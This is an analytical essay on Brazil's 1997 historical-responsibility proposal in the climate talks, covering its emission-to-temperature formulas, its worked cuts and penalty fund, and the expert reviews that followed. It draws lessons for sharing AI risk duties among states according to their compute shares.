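# Historical-responsibility metrics in climate negotiations and their lessons for sharing AI risk duties among states

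## Why climate negotiators turned to past emissions

Historical-responsibility metrics estimate how much of global warming each country's past emissions have caused, so that governments can use the estimates when dividing up the work of cutting emissions. Brazil proposed the best-known one in 1997, during the negotiations for the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emission limits for industrialised countries. Governments did not adopt it, but they had experts study it for about a decade. The experts found that a country's estimated share of warming can change greatly depending on choices that look merely technical. States that want a treaty on the dangers of advanced AI would need to make a similar calculation or find a way to avoid it.

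### Why one year's emissions mislead

Greenhouse gases let sunlight reach the ground but absorb part of the heat it gives off, which warms the lower atmosphere. Among the gases people emit, carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels and clearing forests adds the most warming, followed by methane and nitrous oxide. A few industrial gases add a small amount. Methane stays in the air for about twelve years on average, and nitrous oxide for a little over a century. Carbon dioxide has no single lifetime, because oceans and plants take up part of each year's emissions within decades while a sizeable share remains for many centuries.

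Warming depends on how much gas the air holds, and for a long-lived gas that amount is close to the running total of past emissions. In an invented example, Country A has emitted 100 units a year for a hundred years. Country B emitted 10 units a year for eighty years, then industrialised and has emitted 100 a year for the last twenty. Their current emissions are equal, but A has emitted 10,000 units in total and B 2,800. If the gas never leaves the air, A accounts for 78% of the stock. If the gas decays with methane's twelve-year lifetime, most of A's early emissions have gone, and A accounts for only about 55% of what is left. Carbon dioxide behaves more like the first gas than the second, so countries that industrialised early tend to account for more of the warming than their current emissions would suggest.

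Real figures show the same gap. By the early 2000s, developed countries had produced about three-quarters of cumulative emissions but were producing only half of annual emissions, according to *Global Climate Change Governance*, a policy brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank. Developing countries' emissions were growing twice as fast. Negotiators therefore had good reason to prefer the cumulative figure if they wanted rich countries to carry most of the load, and the annual figure if they represented a rich country.

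The build-up also explains why holding emissions constant does not stabilize the climate. A 1996 ministerial declaration, reprinted in *Global Climate Change* (Morrissey 1996), a briefing for the US Congress, cited scientific advice that global emissions would eventually have to fall to less than half their current level to hold concentrations at even twice the pre-industrial level. Brazil's 1997 proposal was based on the same physics. According to the UNFCCC secretariat's *Scientific and methodological aspects of the proposal by Brazil*, the proposal assumed that a country's true contribution to climate change depends on its cumulative emissions and is not reflected in its emissions in a single year, such as 1990.

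### Brazil's 1991 paper and the climate convention

The argument over the past began well before 1997. In September 1990, government representatives from seventy countries met in Geneva to prepare negotiations on a climate treaty. The decision to negotiate a broad framework convention first, and protocols with detailed commitments later, dates from that meeting, according to *Thirty years on* (Weinger 2023), a history of the talks based on the UN's sound recordings. Diplomats had taken the same approach to protecting the ozone layer, with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Working in two steps made agreement easier, but it also postponed the question of which countries would have to cut emissions, and by how much.

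Delegates were already divided at a world climate conference in Geneva that autumn. Weinger writes that many from industrial states talked about unsettled science and the environment, while those from developing states talked about power, inequality, poverty and development. The UN General Assembly then set up the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, which wrote the convention in five sessions during 1991 and 1992.

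In September 1991, at the third session of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee in Nairobi, Brazil submitted a draft headed "Differentiated responsibilities - differentiated obligations". The secretariat circulated it in *Set of informal papers provided by delegations* (1991). In the draft preamble, the parties affirm that they will take part "in proportion to their historical responsibilities and their capabilities". The draft also invokes the "polluter pays" principle, under which polluters bear the cost of their pollution, and makes developing countries' obligations depend on new money and on technology transfer on preferential terms. One of its general principles gives countries "a common but differentiated responsibility" for counteracting human interference in the climate. Under another, sources of greenhouse gases and sinks, which absorb them (as growing forests do), would receive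 attention according to their "effective net contribution to climate change".

Brazil described the text as based on a compilation of proposals, so some of its phrases may not be Brazil's own. Still, it contains the main idea of 1997 six years earlier. The phrase "in proportion" presupposes that each state's responsibility can be quantified, but the preamble and general principles contain no method for doing so. They do refer to future science that would reduce the uncertainty about what each human activity contributes.

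Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in New York on 9 May 1992, and it entered into force on 21 March 1994 (United Nations, 1992). The convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate. This goal concerns the stock of gas in the air, although the duties the convention gave states concerned their yearly emissions.

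The final wording is more careful than Brazil's draft. The preamble to UNFCCC's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* states as fact that "the largest share of historical and current global emissions" came from developed countries, that emissions per person in developing countries are still relatively low, and that those countries' share will grow as they develop. The text then calls on states to respond according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", dropping the words "historical" and "in proportion". The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities holds that every state must act on a shared problem, but not all to the same degree, and it does not specify what the degree depends on.

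The framework's wording was deliberately vague. IISD recounts that governments agreed that developed countries should take the lead, but disagreed on whether the reason was their past emissions, their greater means, or both. The wording let rich states sign without admitting a debt, while poor states could believe that the text recorded one. This worked well enough for a framework with no binding targets, but it was bound to cause trouble once negotiators had to agree on numbers.

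### Lists of countries and the Berlin Mandate

The convention used lists instead of a formula. Annex I names the industrialised countries, including the former communist states then moving to market economies, which agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Annex II names the Annex I members that must also help developing countries with finance and technology. According to Morrissey in 1996, Annex I had 36 members, counting the European Economic Community as one. Of these, 25 were also in Annex II, and the other 11 were the economies in transition, including Russia and Poland. All other parties counted as developing countries.

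A list is easy to apply, since a state is either on it or not. But it doesn't show how its members differ. The United States and Iceland, for example, were both on both lists. A list also doesn't update automatically as circumstances change. Critics in the 1990s, Morrissey reports, objected that the arrangement had no provision for moving developing countries into Annex I as their economies and emissions grew. Members of the US Congress also worried that the differences in commitments would put American firms at a disadvantage.

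The first conference of the parties met in Berlin in spring 1995 and concluded that the existing commitments were "not adequate". Its decision, the Berlin Mandate, opened talks on a protocol or other legal instrument for the years after 2000. The talks were to set "quantified limitation and reduction objectives" for Annex I countries within time frames such as 2005, 2010 and 2020, and no new commitments for other countries. The 1996 ministerial declaration also asked for the objectives to be legally binding, over the objections of Russia and the oil exporters' bloc. Negotiators were to finish in time for the third conference, in Kyoto in December 1997.

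By 1996 it was fairly clear that only the industrialised countries would get targets, but how to divide the cut among them was undecided. The Alliance of Small Island States wanted Annex I emissions 20% below 1990 levels by 2005. The European Union proposed cuts of 10% by 2005 and 15% to 20% by 2010. As Morrissey reports them, neither proposal distinguished between Annex I countries, although the Mandate called for taking into account different starting points, economic structures and resources, and for "equitable and appropriate contributions" from each country. In May 1997 Brazil tried to fill that gap by proposing a calculation.

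### Contribution, historical responsibility and burden-sharing

Three ideas are easy to confuse in these texts, and Brazil's 1991 draft moves between them within a couple of pages. A contribution is the part of an effect, such as warming, that a calculation traces to one country's activities. Historical responsibility is the claim that a state owes more now because of what it contributed in the past. Burden-sharing means dividing a common task or cost among states by an agreed rule, which may or may not refer to the past.

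Höhne, Blum and colleagues later estimated how much countries across the world had contributed to climate change in *Contributions of individual countries’ emissions to climate change and their uncertainty* (2010). They stated that their paper covered only contributions, meaning the causal relation between a country's emissions and climate change, and that such a result "does not automatically imply who is morally responsible for the effects".

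The separation matters in practice. Two governments can accept the same contribution figure and disagree about what follows from it, for instance because one of them thinks that nobody should pay for harm done before anyone understood it. They can also disagree about history but agree to divide costs by ability to pay. Although a contribution figure is causal, it still depends on judgement. Höhne and colleagues point out that some settings in the calculation cannot be chosen on scientific grounds alone, so part of the dispute over responsibility can recur in the choice of those settings.

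(Treaty texts add a trap of their own. The "contributions" of the Berlin Mandate, like the "nationally determined contributions" of the 2015 Paris Agreement, are what a state gives to the common effort and have nothing to do with its share of the cause.)

### Why the question arises for AI

A few states host nearly all of the most advanced AI development. A chart by the writer Poleg, with data to August 2026, places nearly all of the estimated training compute of frontier models in the United States and China. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it is a rough measure of the effort behind it. The risks do not stay where the training took place. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and no government can recall the copies once others have them. Models that customers rent over the internet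 also spread easily. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how the computing infrastructure that secures the American lead in chips also gives Chinese models a platform to spread. A state with no AI industry can thus be exposed to systems it had no part in making, much as a low-lying island is exposed to other countries' emissions.

Computing hardware is also very unevenly spread. Of the AI computing power installed since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, leaving about 18% for all other countries, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a tracking page by Epoch AI, a research group that works from customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on the same study, reports that the American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half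 of 2026. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than a single Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington.

China's share depends heavily on what one counts. It is about 18% by number of chips, as 何 notes, but 10% by performance, because Chinese buyers rely more on weaker chips. By ownership it is lower still. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by then, roughly a third of all China's computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) similarly treats its own figures for China as lower bounds because the data are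 opaque. Nobody doubts which country is first, but if a treaty charged states in proportion to their computing power, China would owe more than three times as much under one of these counts as under another.

A treaty would need a rule like this to assign AI risk duties, including limits, inspections, reporting or funding, and several proposals already tie these duties to compute. Negotiators could list the states that have duties, as in 1992, and today the list would be short. They could also set each state's duties in proportion to its share of compute, much as Brazil proposed for climate. But American export controls are part of the reason China's share is so small, so one of the two main parties has been helping to determine the other's share. The climate talks did not have this complication in the same form.

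## The Brazilian proposal of 1997

Brazil submitted its proposal on 28 May 1997, two months before the negotiators' next meeting in Bonn. It consisted of a summary, fifteen paragraphs of draft treaty text, and a long explanation with formulas and tables in the appendices. Delegates were by then converging on a cut of around 20% for the industrialised countries by 2010, and some wanted every country to cut by the same percentage, which Brazil called the "flat rate". Brazil objected that a flat rate penalises countries that had kept their emissions low up to 1990, and that these countries would pay more for each further tonne they avoided. It wanted to divide the common cut in proportion to the warming each country had caused.

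The text exists in two versions, a web version from UNFCCC (1997) and a paginated one, UNFCCC's *Implementation of the Berlin Mandate* (1997). They have the same document number and date and almost the same wording, but many of the results in their tables differ. For example, the required cut for the United Kingdom is 63% in the web version and 66% in the paginated one. Nothing in either version shows which is the correction.

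### From emissions to temperature

The draft's central term, "effective emissions", refers to a temperature rise rather than a quantity of gas. A country's effective emissions over a period are the rise in global average surface temperature, at the end of the period, caused by its emissions during the period and by its earlier emissions still in the air at the start. Brazil preferred temperature to annual emissions because temperature is more directly related to climate damage. The calculation uses net emissions (human emissions minus human removals) of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide.

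The calculation first turns emissions into a concentration. Each year's emission enters the air and then decays at a steady rate, so the concentration ρ of a gas at time t is the sum of what remains of all the earlier emissions:

ρ(t) = C ∫ ε(t′) e^(−(t − t′)/τ) dt′

Here ε is the annual emission, τ is the decay time of the gas, and C is a constant fitted separately for each gas. The UNFCCC's paginated version lists decay times of 140 years for carbon dioxide, 12.2 years for methane and 120 years for nitrous oxide. About 80% of the carbon dioxide emitted in 1990 would still be in the air in 2020, compared with 8% of the methane.

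The concentration then determines how fast the surface gains heat. Brazil treated this rate as proportional to the concentration, ΔF = kρ, again with a different constant for each gas. With carbon dioxide at 1, it put methane at 58 and nitrous oxide at 206. Finally the heat builds up over the years, so the temperature rise is proportional to the sum of all the concentrations along the way:

ΔT(t) = β ∫ ρ(t′) dt′

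The constant β includes k and the other physical factors. The temperature formula therefore contains one running total inside another. Miguez and Oliveira (2011), in *The importance of historical responsibility in the context of the international regime*, describe global warming as a "double accumulation process", which is why old emissions weigh so heavily in the result. With a decay time of 140 years, a tonne of carbon emitted in 1990 adds up to about 27 tonne-years in the air by 2020, while a tonne emitted in 2010 adds up to just under 10. The older tonne counts for almost three times as much, even though part of it has left the air. Brazil reported its results in a unit of this kind, the GtCy. One GtCy is a billion tonnes of carbon in the air for one year and corresponds to roughly 0.000016°C.

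The industrialised countries' combined share rises with each of the two steps. According to the charts in the paginated version, Annex I countries produced 75% of carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, but accounted for 79% of the concentration that year and 88% of the temperature increase. José Miguez of Brazil's science ministry later presented the 75% and 88% figures together in a slide presentation (Miguez, in *Responsibility and Climate Change*). Brazil also projected the shares forward with a standard emissions scenario. Developing countries' annual emissions would match those of Annex I in 2037, but their contribution to warming would not do so until 2147, or 2162 in the paginated version.

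The last step is to calculate each country's share by dividing its effective emissions by the total for Annex I. As Brazil pointed out, this removes much of the scientific uncertainty. Scientists at the time estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause between 1.5 and 4.5°C of warming, but a higher or lower value changes every country's figure by the same factor, so the shares stay the same.

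That argument covers the strength of the warming but not its timing. Brazil had fitted its constants to the output of an established climate model, MAGICC, for 1990 to 2020, and claimed accuracy for its own simple model only over periods of about thirty years. But the shares depended on emissions going back to 1840. Two years later, den Elzen, Berk and colleagues judged the original method "scientifically incorrect" in *The Brazilian Proposal and other Options for International Burden Sharing*. Brazil had revised the method by then.

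### The common target

Brazil proposed emission cuts only for Annex I countries, in keeping with the Berlin Mandate. It defined the reduction the group must achieve as the difference in warming between two scenarios. In the first, which it called the reference, Annex I emissions of the three gases stay at their 1990 level until 2020. In the second, the ceiling, they stay at that level until 2000 and then fall steadily to 30% below it in 2020, which leads to slightly less warming. The draft treaty text split the required reduction into targets for four five-year periods, beginning in 2001.

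Each country's share of this reduction would equal its share of the group's warming. Past emissions affect how the reduction is divided but not its total size, because both imagined futures begin with a 1990 atmosphere free of human-made gas.

Brazil wanted to recalculate each country's share for every five-year target, using emissions and concentrations in the preceding period. If a country cut emissions early, its share would therefore shrink, but slowly, because most of the share came from gas emitted long before. Within its ceiling, a country could choose which gases to reduce and when, since only the combined effect on temperature mattered.

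Brazil considered dividing the burden by cost, as economists usually would, but thought governments were unlikely to agree on how to evaluate costs. It intended the formula's results as a starting point for negotiations in which countries could cite the special circumstances that the convention recognises. The formula was therefore less automatic than its critics and some of its admirers tend to suggest.

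### A worked example with a 20% cut

To show what the rule would mean for individual countries, Brazil used the 20% cut by 2010 that the small island states had proposed, rather than its own target. It counted only carbon dioxide and assumed that emissions would hold steady until 2000 and fall evenly after that.

The result for each country follows from two shares. One leaves out everything emitted before 1990 and is close to the country's share of current emissions. The other includes the past. The required cut is then

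required cut = 20% × (share with past emissions ÷ share without them)

The United Kingdom's figures in the web version show why this works. If Annex I emissions stayed at the 1990 level, they would add 866.9 GtCy of warming between 1990 and 2010, and the 20% cut would remove 18.7 GtCy of that. The United Kingdom has 13.54% of the responsibility when its past emissions are counted, so it must remove 2.53 GtCy. But its new emissions would add only 37.1 GtCy, and cutting them by 20% would remove only 0.80 GtCy. The required reduction is about 3.16 times as large, so the United Kingdom must cut its emissions by 63%.

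| Country | Share without past emissions | Share with past emissions | Required cut by 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.28% | 13.54% | 63% |
| Belgium | 0.79% | 1.48% | 37% |
| Germany | 7.35% | 10.07% | 27% |
| France | 2.75% | 3.35% | 24% |
| United States | 36.86% | 41.94% | 23% |
| Canada | 3.22% | 2.60% | 16% |
| Russia | 18.02% | 10.37% | 12% |
| Japan | 8.09% | 3.83% | 9% |
| Greece | 0.53% | 0.20% | 7% |

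A country whose two shares are equal would cut its emissions by exactly 20%. Brazil noted that leaving past emissions out of the calculation gives the same result as a flat rate, with every country cutting by 20%. The United States, despite its size, ends up close to the average. The big differences are between countries like the United Kingdom and Japan. Japan emitted nearly twice as much carbon dioxide as the United Kingdom in 1990, but the United Kingdom would have had to cut its annual emissions by about three and a half times as many tonnes.

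The two versions differ in the warming attributed to new emissions. In both, the warming from Annex I emissions before 1990 is 6,730 GtCy, but the warming from the same levels of new emissions is 867 GtCy in the web version and 418 in the paginated one. A single formula should treat a tonne from 1989 and a tonne from 1991 almost the same way, so at least one version must apply different constants to old and new emissions. The effect on the cuts is fairly small. From the web version to the paginated one, Japan's cut falls from 9.5% to 8.8% and the American cut rises from 22.8% to 22.9%. Emissions before 1990 dominate the shares in both, accounting for 89% of the total warming in the web version and 94% in the paginated one.

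In the web version, the 20% cut lowers the temperature in 2010 by only 0.0003°C, about 2% of the warming that new Annex I emissions would cause over the two decades. Most of that warming comes from emissions in the 1990s, before the cuts begin, and the later cuts have little time to take effect. Even if Annex I emissions fell to zero in 2010, that warming would be only 11% lower. These figures accurately reflect how slowly the climate responds, but they probably did not help Brazil persuade ministers who wanted visible results within a decade.

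### Cuts of more than 100%

The required cut rises in proportion to the collective target, and the formula does not cap it at 100%. According to Brazil's table, the United States would have to cut its emissions by 92% if Annex I as a whole cut by 80%, by 103% if the group cut by 90%, and by 115% if the group cut to zero.

The United Kingdom reaches the limit much sooner. With the shares in the web version, it would have to cut its emissions by more than 100% once the collective target passed 32%. Brazil proposed a target of 30% by 2020, which on the same shares would require the United Kingdom to cut its emissions by 95%. This is only a rough guide, because the draft text would have recalculated the shares for each period, but it suggests that the proposal was close to unworkable at Brazil's own target.

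The proposal divides emission cuts according to past emissions, but a country can only reduce its present ones. If Annex I as a whole were to reach net zero, Japan would need to cut its emissions by only 47% from the 1990 level. Other countries would have to make up for this by absorbing more carbon than they released, and the United Kingdom's cut would be 316%. To meet such a target, a country would have needed enormous new forests or, as the proposal allowed, could have bought the difference from countries with spare emission allowances. Past a certain point, the rule therefore assigns payments rather than emission cuts. Brazil did not discuss this, although its own table included the high percentages.

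### Where the shares came from

Brazil based all of these shares on a single dataset, published by the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which gave each country's annual carbon dioxide emissions from energy use and cement production for 1950 to 1990. Brazil left out land use and other gases, arguing that the omitted sources made up a small part of the effect and that no comparable country data were readily available.

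Brazil estimated each country's emissions before 1950 without using records from those years. It fitted an exponential curve to the country's emissions from 1950 to 1973, a period when world emissions had grown smoothly, and extended the curve back to 1840.

Such a curve is very sensitive to the growth rate. Suppose that two countries each emitted 100 units in 1950, and that emissions then grew by 1% a year in the first and by 8% a year in the second. The backward curves give the first country about 6,700 units between 1840 and 1950 and the second 1,250, regardless of what either actually burned in that period. The double accumulation widens the gap further. With Brazil's decay time, the first country's early emissions account for 7.6 times as much warming by 1990 as the second's.

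The method gives the right answer if a country grew at the same pace before and after 1950. But economies that industrialised early tended to grow quickly at first and more slowly later, and the method applies the slower rate to the earlier years, which makes their totals too high. If the first country had reached its 100 units by growing 3% a year, its true total before 1950 would be about 3,200 units, less than half of the extrapolated figure. For a country in the middle of a postwar boom, the method gives too low a total. If the second country had been growing at 4% before 1950, its true total would be about 2,500 units, twice the extrapolated figure. Britain resembles the first country and Japan the second, so the extrapolation probably exaggerated the real difference between their historical shares.

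This greatly affects the required cuts. In the web version, the United Kingdom's emissions before 1990 account for about 990 GtCy of warming. If the true figure were half of that and other countries' figures stayed the same, the United Kingdom's share would fall from 13.5% to 7.5% and its required cut from 63% to 35%. That cut would still be well above average, as expected for the country that industrialised first.

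Later data for Annex I as a whole point in the same direction. Miguez and Oliveira compare the original result with one from the World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington:

| | Brazilian proposal, to 1990 | World Resources Institute, to 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I | 89.65% | 73.52% |
| China | 3.05% | 8.39% |
| India | 0.90% | 2.22% |
| South Africa | 0.21% | 1.10% |
| Brazil | 0.32% | 0.80% |

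The comparison is loose because the later series covers fifteen more years, during which developing countries grew quickly, and because the institute probably used a different method, according to Miguez and Oliveira. But Brazil itself projected that the Annex I share would fall only five points, from 88% in 1990 to 83% in 2010, so the extra years are unlikely to explain a sixteen-point gap. The title of edie's news report on a Dutch study, *Climate proposal overestimates industrialised countries contribution to CO2 increases*, indicates an error in the same direction, though the formulas may have contributed to it as much as the data.

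The dataset also affected the results for the successors of states that had broken up. Brazil generally divided the former state's emissions among them in proportion to what each emitted in 1990. Successors of the same state therefore have the same ratio of past to present emissions and the same required cut, which is 11.51% for Russia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and 18.22% for the Czech Republic and Slovakia. The method was a sensible stopgap, but it meant that the "historical" shares for much of eastern Europe did not reflect each country's own industrial history.

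### The penalty and the clean development fund

Under Brazil's proposal, officials would check every five years whether each Annex I country's effective emissions had exceeded its ceiling. A country above its ceiling would pay $3.33 for each excess tonne-year of carbon.

The rate of $3.33 per tonne-year comes from the formula 20/(n + 1) dollars, where n is the length of the evaluation period in years, here five. If a country emits one excess tonne of carbon in each of the five years, its excess emissions add up to 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 tonne-years by the end of the period, ignoring a small amount of decay. The country therefore owes $50, or $10 per excess tonne. Brazil described $10 as a price likely to prompt "non-regret" measures in developing countries, meaning those worth taking even without a climate benefit.

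A country that expected to exceed its ceiling could also buy unused allowance from another Annex I country at a market price. Brazil noted that penalties would therefore fall due only if the group as a whole missed its target. The penalty would also have limited the cost of a target, because no government would pay another more than $3.33 for allowance when the penalty for going without it was $3.33. The United Kingdom's 63% target was therefore less harsh than it looks, since a country with an impossible target could simply have paid, unless other governments treated the payment itself as a disgrace.

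Brazil used the United States as an example. It took reported American emissions for 1990 to 1994 and assumed that they would then return to the 1990 level and stay there until 2010. That would have met the aim of the 1992 convention, but the country would still have exceeded its proposed ceiling, by 17.4 GtCy in the web version of the proposal and 8.4 GtCy in the paginated one. Brazil did not convert the excess into dollars. Applying its formula to a single twenty-year period gives a charge of roughly $16.5 billion or $8 billion, depending on which version is right.

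The penalties were to go into a "clean development fund" for countries outside Annex I, controlled by the convention's existing financial mechanism. Developing countries could voluntarily apply for money for projects that reduced emissions, and up to 10% of the fund in any year could go to climate adaptation projects.

Brazil divided the fund by the same measure as the cuts. Each developing country could receive at most a share of the fund equal to its share of the warming caused by developing countries. In the web version's simulation, China could draw 29.8% of the fund, India 8.6%, Mexico 4.5% and Brazil 3.0%. Unclaimed money would carry over to the next period. Brazil reasoned that the fund should promote mitigation "where it matters most". This makes some sense as a way of buying emission cuts, since a country that emits little has little to reduce.

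This way of dividing the fund fits poorly with the rest of the proposal. Annex I countries bore a larger burden the more they had contributed to warming, while for other countries a larger contribution brought a larger share of the fund. The countries most exposed to climate change were therefore entitled to very little. Bangladesh's share was 0.17% and that of the Maldives was 0.0007%, so the Maldives would have received about $120,000 of a $16.5 billion payment. Brazil described the proposal as neutral towards itself because its share of the fund was in line with its contribution. The two were in line, but Brazil was also one of the few countries with a sizeable claim on the fund and, as a developing country, did not have to cut its emissions.

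### What became of it at Kyoto

Governments did not adopt Brazil's formula when they met in Kyoto in December 1997. The protocol commits the industrialised countries to cut their combined emissions to at least 5% below the 1990 level in 2008 to 2012, and an annex gives each country its own percentage. The targets differed between countries, as Brazil had wanted, but governments negotiated them. Miguez and Oliveira complain that nobody at Kyoto tried to set objective criteria for how much to cut and for how long, or to work out how the agreed cuts would affect the temperature.

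They go further and argue that, judged by its effect on greenhouse warming, Kyoto was a step back from the earlier, non-binding aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels by 2000 and holding them there. This depends on the emissions assumed for the years in between. If emissions rise well above the 1990 level before falling below it, total emissions can be larger than under the earlier aim. Brazil's measure would have counted such a rise, but Kyoto's target covers only a few years around 2010 and does not.

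According to Qaiyum's article *A Brazilian Proposal*, in the Indian magazine *Down To Earth*, the United States unexpectedly approved of the idea of the fund. A group of negotiators that included Americans, Japanese, Brazilians and Chinese then drafted an outline for the Clean Development Mechanism. The UNFCCC notes that this mechanism, Article 12 of the protocol, had "overtaken" Brazil's fund.

The Clean Development Mechanism kept the first two words of the proposed Clean Development Fund's name and the idea that money from rich countries should pay for emission cuts in poor ones, but most of the rest changed. Under Brazil's plan, a rich country would have paid a fixed rate after missing its target, and a formula would have limited how much each developing country could receive. Under the mechanism, a government or company invests in a project in a developing country and receives credits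 for the emissions avoided, which count towards the rich country's target. Payment became a way to comply with the protocol rather than a penalty for missing a target, and investors could choose projects wherever reductions were cheapest.

Qaiyum regards this as a perversion of the original idea. By her account, South Africa objected that the draft did not limit how much of its effort a country could make abroad, and India also opposed the mechanism, but Latin American and small island states supported it and the United States pressed for it. Her criticism is partly right, because the mechanism no longer linked payment to past emissions. But she overstates the contrast. Brazil's fund would also have let a rich country emit more than its share and pay for reductions elsewhere, at $10 a tonne, and Brazil was in the group that drafted the replacement.

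The formula itself survived as a subject of study. Many developing countries liked it because it took account of historical emissions, according to *The Brazilian Proposal evaluated*, published by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. It had too much support to be dropped, though not enough to be adopted. The conference referred the proposal to the convention's scientific advisory body for a study of its methods, which den Elzen and Schaeffer (2000), in *Assessment of major uncertainties in calculating regional contributions to climate change*, describe as a way to keep the concept on the agenda. When that body's delegates discussed the proposal in Bonn in June 1998, China backed Brazil. The European Union, the United States, Switzerland and Australia raised doubts about the reconstruction of historical emissions, among other things, and Qaiyum reports that even Greenpeace thought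 the methodology needed improvement. Brazil offered to hold a workshop.

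## What the expert reviews of the proposal found

Scientists reviewed Brazil's proposal for about ten years. They first corrected its physics, which lowered the industrialised countries' share of the warming. They then ran several climate models on the same data and found that countries' shares hardly depend on the model used but can change greatly with other choices, such as which gases to count.

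Within about two years of the Kyoto conference, researchers in China, Canada, France, the United States, Australia and the Netherlands had examined the proposal. They found similar flaws, according to den Elzen and Schaeffer, who both worked at RIVM, the Dutch national institute of public health and the environment. RIVM published its own evaluation in July 1999, two months after Brazil held its promised workshop in Cachoeira Paulista.

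### Why the first method overstated the industrialised countries' share

Brazil's 1997 formula assumed that temperature is proportional to the running total of past concentrations. Under this formula, if the amount of gas in the air stays constant, the planet keeps warming at the same rate forever. But a warmer surface gives off more heat, so the warming actually slows and eventually stops. According to the UNFCCC, the experts who met in Bonn in 2001 noted that Brazil's assumption is valid only for very short periods.

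The error overstates the share of warming caused by countries that emitted early. Suppose one unit of Country A's gas has been in the air for 100 years, and one unit of Country B's for 20 years. The 1997 formula gives A 100 units of warming and B 20, so A's share is 83%. But most of the warming from B's gas has already happened by year 20, and A's gas has added rather little since its early decades. With the response times that den Elzen and Schaeffer list for ten runs of other climate models, A's share is between 53% and 60%.

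RIVM's evaluation made the same criticism. According to edie, its researchers objected to the long delay the method implied between a country's contribution to concentrations and its contribution to temperature. In most other models, temperature begins to respond within a few years.

The single decay time that Brazil had given carbon dioxide was also too simple. *Scientific and methodological aspects of the Brazilian Proposal* (den Elzen and Metz, 2001) compared forecasts of the carbon dioxide concentration in 2100. In a standard scenario with rising emissions, the original model forecast 800 parts per million, while two established models forecast 690 and 710. In a scenario designed to level off at 450 parts per million, the original model forecast only 380. The formula therefore overestimated how much gas stayed in the air when emissions were growing and underestimated it once they had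 fallen.

### Brazil's revised method

Brazil corrected the temperature step in a series of updates between November 1998 and January 2000. The revised version belongs to a standard family of formulas in which warming arrives in two parts, one fast and one slow:

ΔT(t) = S ∫ F(t′) [ (a/τ₁) e^(−(t − t′)/τ₁) + ((1 − a)/τ₂) e^(−(t − t′)/τ₂) ] dt′

F is the radiative forcing, the extra energy that the added gas traps. S is the warming that one unit of forcing eventually causes. A fraction a of this warming arrives with the short response time τ₁, and the rest with the long response time τ₂. The temperature now approaches a limit when forcing is constant.

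In Brazil's revised model, 63% of the warming had a response time of 20 years and the other 37% had a response time of 990 years. In the ten other runs, the fast response time was always below 15 years and the slow response time was never above 432 years. Brazil's revised model was still slower than the others, which again favours late emitters. In the example above, it gives Country A 62%, which is far closer to the other models' results than 83% but still higher than any of them.

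RIVM considered the revision a major improvement. According to edie, it still objected that the model included carbon absorbed by oceans but ignored carbon absorbed by plants and soils, and so overstated the industrialised countries' contribution. Den Elzen and Metz likewise concluded two years later that the model underestimated the developing countries' contribution. Den Elzen and colleagues wrote that Brazil could correct all the remaining shortcomings or adopt techniques from existing models.

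### Does uncertainty about climate sensitivity cancel out?

Brazil had claimed that the shares in its proposal did not depend on climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Den Elzen and Schaeffer tested this in 2000. They calculated the contributions of thirteen world regions with RIVM's simple climate model, using fossil-fuel emissions from 1751 onwards, and then replaced its temperature response with those of the larger models.

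In the formula above, climate sensitivity enters only through S, which cancels when a region's warming is divided by the world total. As expected, varying the sensitivity across the whole accepted range greatly changed the projected temperature but had no effect on the shares. Only the response times affected the shares, and the effect was small, with the projected Annex I share in 2100 ranging from 39.5% to 42.1%.

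The climate's response time matters more for a country whose emissions are growing quickly, because much of the warming from its recent emissions has yet to occur. India's projected share in 2050 ranged from 6.2% with a slow-responding climate to 6.9% with a fast-responding one, a difference of about a tenth. China's projected share in 2020 varied by a similar proportion, from 10% to 11.3%.

Brazil was therefore right about the strength of the warming if S is constant, but it may not be quite constant. In a long run of one British climate model, the sensitivity was about 2.6°C for the first two centuries but had risen to 3.8°C by the end of the ninth. In an Australian model, it fell. If S changes over time, it no longer cancels exactly, though this seems to matter little for shares of warming over a century or two. The cancellation also helps only to divide a burden of a given size. A government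 that wanted to charge countries for the damage they had caused would need to know the absolute warming, which is subject to the full uncertainty in S.

Uncertainty in the emission data affected the results far more than uncertainty in the climate physics. Den Elzen and Schaeffer varied the estimate of carbon released by deforestation and other land-use changes within the range scientists then accepted, and adjusted natural uptake so that the model still matched the measured carbon dioxide concentration. The Annex I share of the warming in 1990 then ranged from 57% to 75%, with a central estimate of 65%.

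These ranges narrowed for most regions when the researchers divided responsibility only among Annex I members, as Brazil had intended. The former Soviet Union and Oceania were exceptions, probably because of how the researchers scaled land-use emissions. This result makes the proposal look somewhat better than it should, because the calculation treated western Europe as one region and so could not show errors in the figure for the United Kingdom, which had the highest required cut in Brazil's example.

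### The model comparison of 2001–2002

The formal review under the convention started slowly. In October 1999 the convention's scientific advisory body was considering draft conclusions that commended Brazil and asked the secretariat to organise an expert review, with a view to "future discussions on global burden-sharing issues" (UNFCCC circulated the text). Few governments nominated experts, and none sent information. Fourteen scientists met in Bonn in May 2001, chaired by Bert Metz of RIVM. They left aside Brazil's target and penalty fund, and disagreed about whether the phrase "scientific and methodological aspects" covered only the calculation or a good deal more.

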